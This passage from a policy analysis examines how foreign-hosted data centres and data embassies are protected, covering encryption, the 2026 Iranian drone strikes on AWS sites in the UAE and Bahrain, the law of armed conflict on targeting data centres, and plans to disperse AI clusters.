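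A hosting treaty can prevent the host country from restricting encryption. For example, Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg allows Estonia to use any encryption it likes. A company without a treaty should get any necessary approvals before it ships its hardware security modules, and should check whether those approvals could lapse or the host could withdraw them.

### What encryption leaves exposed

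Good encryption can keep a stored register secret from an American judge, the data centre's operator and the host country's police if the keys are held elsewhere. Processing the register in the data centre is riskier, though confidential computing still makes it hard for the operator to read the data or for a court to obtain it through the operator.

Encryption does not keep the machines running if the landlord locks the gate or the host cuts the power, and it does not protect the hardware. Police who seize a rack of AI chips cannot read the encrypted model on them, but with the necessary software and engineers they can clear the memory and load a different one. Remote disabling could make the chips worthless to whoever seized them. The owner would want to control the off switch, and a host that had just agreed to supply a gigawatt of power would want to know who else could use that switch.

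## What protects the site in a war?

A drone can damage a data centre even if encryption keeps its files secret and a treaty keeps the host state's police out. In 2026 Iranian drones damaged data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, two countries that want to host other countries' data.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states, several of which host American forces.

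Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several *availability zones* with separate power supplies, so a fault in one should not affect the others. According to the company's notices, objects struck a data centre in the UAE on the afternoon of 1 March and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators. The next morning a second UAE zone lost power, and so did one in Bahrain, where a drone had come down near a data centre. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from the firefighting.

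Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone, but the UAE region had lost two of its three. Customers there could not start new machines, and many attempts to save or read files failed. The services that went down included banking, payments, delivery apps and business software, according to Fortune (2026).

Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again in late March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. On 2 April Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*. AWS lost a second Bahraini zone in April, which took the whole region out of service. The IRGC claimed more strikes in July, but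 Amazon did not confirm them on its status page.

On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The company is replacing the equipment, but in mid-November it still listed both regions as disrupted, more than eight months after the first strike.

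UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls the March attack the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centres of this kind. Russia's earlier targets in Ukraine were government sites.

### Iran's reasons

Iranian state media reported that the IRGC attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran also argued that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations, according to Lawfare. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and no public evidence shows that any military used these buildings.

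The suspicion had some basis. Amazon is one of four companies with a large cloud contract from the US military. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces identify and prioritise about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that American rules normally require contractors to store military data in the United States or on US military premises. The article says a military would be more likely to use a Gulf site to run AI than to store data, because nearby machines respond faster.

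Iran may also have had a broader purpose. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* argues that such strikes hurt America's Gulf allies and use up their air defences. The IRGC said its April strike was retaliation for "assassinations" of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). In July it cited American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

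Both sides attacked data centres. Lawfare reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. Iranian news agencies then listed dozens of facilities in the region as "enemy technology infrastructure".

### When may an army attack a data centre?

A host state's promise of inviolability binds only the host, so a third state that fired a missile at Estonia's server room in Luxembourg would not breach it. The attacker would still have to obey the United Nations Charter, which forbids attacks on other states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. It would also have to obey the law of armed conflict, which applies to both sides whoever started the war.

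Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is a civilian object unless it qualifies as a *military objective*. To qualify, it must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This test comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined, but the test binds them as customary law.

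An attacker may lawfully target a data centre only if that building serves the military, or if the attacker has good reason to expect that it will, according to Just Security. A contract between the operator and an army is not enough. A hall that runs a targeting system during the war would meet the test, but one where a company trained the same system a year earlier would not if the military no longer used the hall.

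The attacker must establish that the building is a military objective before firing and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian in case of doubt. An attack to discover what a data centre does is therefore unlawful. Retaliation does not make a civilian building a military objective. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon site was very likely purely civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. That seems the better view on the public evidence, though secret military use of the buildings could change it.

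### One building, civilian and military customers

If an army rents 50 of the 1,000 racks in a commercial data hall and uses them to plan air strikes, the entire building can become a military objective, even if a foreign government keeps its tax register in another rack. This is the dominant legal view, as the lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz explained to The Intercept (2026).

The attack must still satisfy the rule of *proportionality*, which means that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible *precautions* to reduce that harm, such as choosing a different weapon.

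States disagree about whether damage to the other 950 racks counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective, so an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian racks inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh it. Under that view, the attacker would also have to consider a less destructive method, such as a cyber operation that disabled only the army's servers. Both sides agree that harm to people in the building and damage to neighbouring buildings count.

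Harm outside the data centre can count too. A planner would have to include foreseeable patient deaths caused by the failure of a hospital's systems. Inconvenience, such as a day without a banking app, does not count. It is unsettled whether a serious loss of service counts if nobody is hurt and nothing is physically damaged.

Secrecy weakens the protection of civilian customers, because operators rarely reveal what a building hosts and an attacker has to consider only foreseeable effects. A guest state could tell the warring parties that a site holds only civil registers, but this would also reveal where the registers are.

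According to UNIDIR and Just Security, a data centre can be a military objective even if copies of its military data exist elsewhere. Just Security adds that the copies reduce the military advantage of destroying the centre, so the law allows the attacker to cause less civilian harm.

### Is data an object?

The law of war protects civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether the word includes data. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought it did not, because data is intangible. On that view, an enemy that wiped a land register over the network without breaking any machine might not have attacked a civilian object. The Red Cross argues against this view because it would give essential digital records less protection than paper ones.

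The dispute over whether data is an object matters less in a missile strike, because disks and buildings are certainly objects. But it still affects proportionality. If data is not an object, the harm counted when a strike destroys the only copy of a register may be little more than the price of the disks, plus any foreseeable injuries or physical damage that follow.

UNIDIR notes that treating data as an object might also make military data a lawful target in itself, which could justify destroying some of the equipment that holds it.

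### What military customers mean for the host

A host that accepts foreign military or intelligence work may make the data centre a lawful target and endanger everyone else who uses it. If the site is attacked, the fire and the loss of services happen in the host's territory, usually far from the state that owns the military data.

States at war must take feasible steps to protect the civilians and civilian objects under their control. For data centres, Just Security suggests keeping military systems in separate buildings or, if that is impossible, away from critical civilian data such as health records. South Korea has a separate defence data centre, and a North Korean attack on it did not affect civilian services. Israel argues that commercial clouds offer capabilities that state-owned centres cannot match.

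SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, goes further and argues that data centres should not be lawful targets. That is not current law, and armies would be unlikely to accept it while they depend on commercial clouds. SMEX also wants governments, operators and tenants to take precautions that keep data centres from becoming lawful targets. A host could write these precautions into its contracts now.

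A host that wants to stay neutral also has duties under Hague Convention V of 1907. It must not let a warring state set up a wireless station on its territory to communicate with that state's forces, but it need not stop either side from using privately owned telegraph and telephone lines, as long as it treats both sides equally. A public cloud open to all customers resembles those telephone lines, at least when it only carries messages, while a data hall reserved for one army looks more like the forbidden wireless station. Analysing intelligence on a public cloud falls between the two, and the 1907 text does not settle whether a neutral host may allow it.

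If a neutral host fails to stop a serious violation by one side, many states accept that the other side may act against the violation on the host's territory. UNIDIR warns that strikes on data centres in neutral countries could spread a war well beyond the original fighting.

A host with no right to inspect the server room, like Luxembourg in Estonia's case, could not tell whether the room held military records. If Russia attacked Estonia, Luxembourg would probably not be neutral anyway, since both belong to NATO. A host outside its guest's alliance would have more reason to insist that the guest do no military work there and that an auditor check compliance.

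### Who has to defend the site?

Air defence is the host state's job. Companies can hire guards and install stronger doors, but they do not normally own missile interceptors. UNIDIR points out that operators plan for hackers and natural disasters but not for military attack, and that the largest sites are hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect.

Estonia's agreement obliges Luxembourg to protect the server room, but a small host has limited means of stopping missiles. Luxembourg has no fighter jets and relies on its allies to police its airspace. A state choosing a host should therefore consider the host's air defences and alliances as well as its courts.

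Leeds Beckett University (2026) examines whether companies could use investment treaties to seek compensation for data centres damaged in war. Many of these treaties require host states to give investments "full protection and security", but tribunals have generally understood this as a duty to take reasonable care, not a guarantee. In 1990 arbitrators ordered Sri Lanka to compensate a foreign investor whose shrimp farm was destroyed during a military operation, because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. Amazon would also have to show that Bahrain had failed to take reasonable care, which a successful drone strike alone would not prove. Compensation from Iran would be even harder to collect.

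### The new plan for Abu Dhabi

In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE, the first large cluster of the UAE-US AI campus, as a potential target. The video showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. An attack aimed only at the base could still hit the campus, much as a drone that landed near Amazon's site in Bahrain damaged it.

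In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plan for a single 5-gigawatt campus, citing six unnamed people (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase would continue near the air base with added protection, while the rest would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling, drone and missile interceptors, and jamming equipment. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to being final. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

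Facilities for the most sensitive data, including military data, might go inside mountains. This would also help separate military from civilian work, as the law encourages. Interceptors offer protection but also add risk, because a battery is itself a military objective and would stand close to the civilian building it protects.

Dispersing the data centres would limit the damage from one strike, but the UAE would have more sites, power lines and cooling systems to defend. Amazon's UAE region was already spread over three zones, and it lost two of them in less than a day. Several sites within range of the same drones offer much less protection than sites in different countries.

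### Copies abroad or fewer clusters abroad?

Supporters of data embassies can cite the strikes as evidence that governments need copies of their data in several countries. Amazon customers with a copy outside the region recovered, but data held only in Bahrain is gone. A foreign company that relied on Bahrain's 2018 law could have lost its files even though its own country's law still applied to them. Ukraine's parliament acted on a similar concern about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, when it changed the law to let government data move to the cloud.

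*Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk* (Davison, 2026) reports a Gartner forecast that at least 15 per cent of nations in volatile regions will make formal data-embassy agreements by 2029. The forecast does not list the volatile regions, so it will be hard to check. If they contained 40 countries, 15 per cent would be six. Only a few nations have such agreements now, and treaties take years to negotiate, so even six by 2029 would be a marked change.

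Gartner's Daniel Nieto told Allan that a data embassy should run a constantly updated copy of the government's systems and take over automatically in a crisis. That would keep tax and property services open, but mistakes and malicious deletions could also spread to the copy within seconds, so a government would still need older, offline backups.

The strikes also support the opposite conclusion, that states should avoid concentrating computing power abroad. This argument is much stronger for AI clusters than for registers.

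| | Government register | One-gigawatt AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| What a second site needs | A few racks and a current copy | Another gigawatt of power and chips |
| Rough cost of a full spare | Small for most governments | About $44 billion |
| Time to resume after a strike | Minutes to days, if the copy is ready | Years, unless spare capacity exists |
| What copying saves | Nearly everything of value | The model and the progress of its training |

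After a strike, a developer that had stored its model weights and training progress in another country would lose only the work done since the last save, but it would have nowhere to continue training. Few companies would keep a gigawatt of chips idle as a backup, and renting that much capacity at short notice may be impossible during a shortage.

A developer can fairly easily spread the work of answering users' requests over many smaller sites, because each site can run its own copy of the model. Training is harder to split. The chips constantly exchange data, so distant sites need expensive connections and methods that tolerate delay.

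A small state next to a hostile neighbour may find that its clusters are safer in a distant ally's territory than at home, and it may lack the electricity for a large cluster anyway. The United States has more choice, since its domestic sites are far beyond the range of the drones that hit the Gulf. The strikes give Washington a good reason to limit how much of its essential AI capacity depends on any one foreign region. They also give any government that wants to protect its land register a reason to send a copy abroad, preferably to a country that the same war is unlikely to reach.
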